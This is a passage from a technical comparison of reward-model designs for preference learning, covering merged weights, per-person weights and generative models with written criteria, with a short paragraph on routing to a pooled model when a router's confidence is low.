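| Merged weights (DogeRM) | A specialised language model and a small validation set | One network | One pass | Same as a pooled model | Merging again can shift every task |
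| Weights for each person | About 10 to 30 comparisons per person | One network plus a few dozen numbers per person | One pass | The person's usual weights apply | Other people's weights stay the same |
| Generative model with written criteria | Instructions, perhaps a few examples | One network, often a large one | One pass plus hundreds of written tokens | Model writes new criteria | New instructions leave other tasks alone |

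When a router's confidence is low, the developer can use a pooled model instead of an expert. In the adapter design, the shared network without any adapter can serve as the pooled model, provided it had preference training before the developer froze it. The confidence threshold needs care, because a router can be confident and wrong about a prompt unlike anything in its training data.
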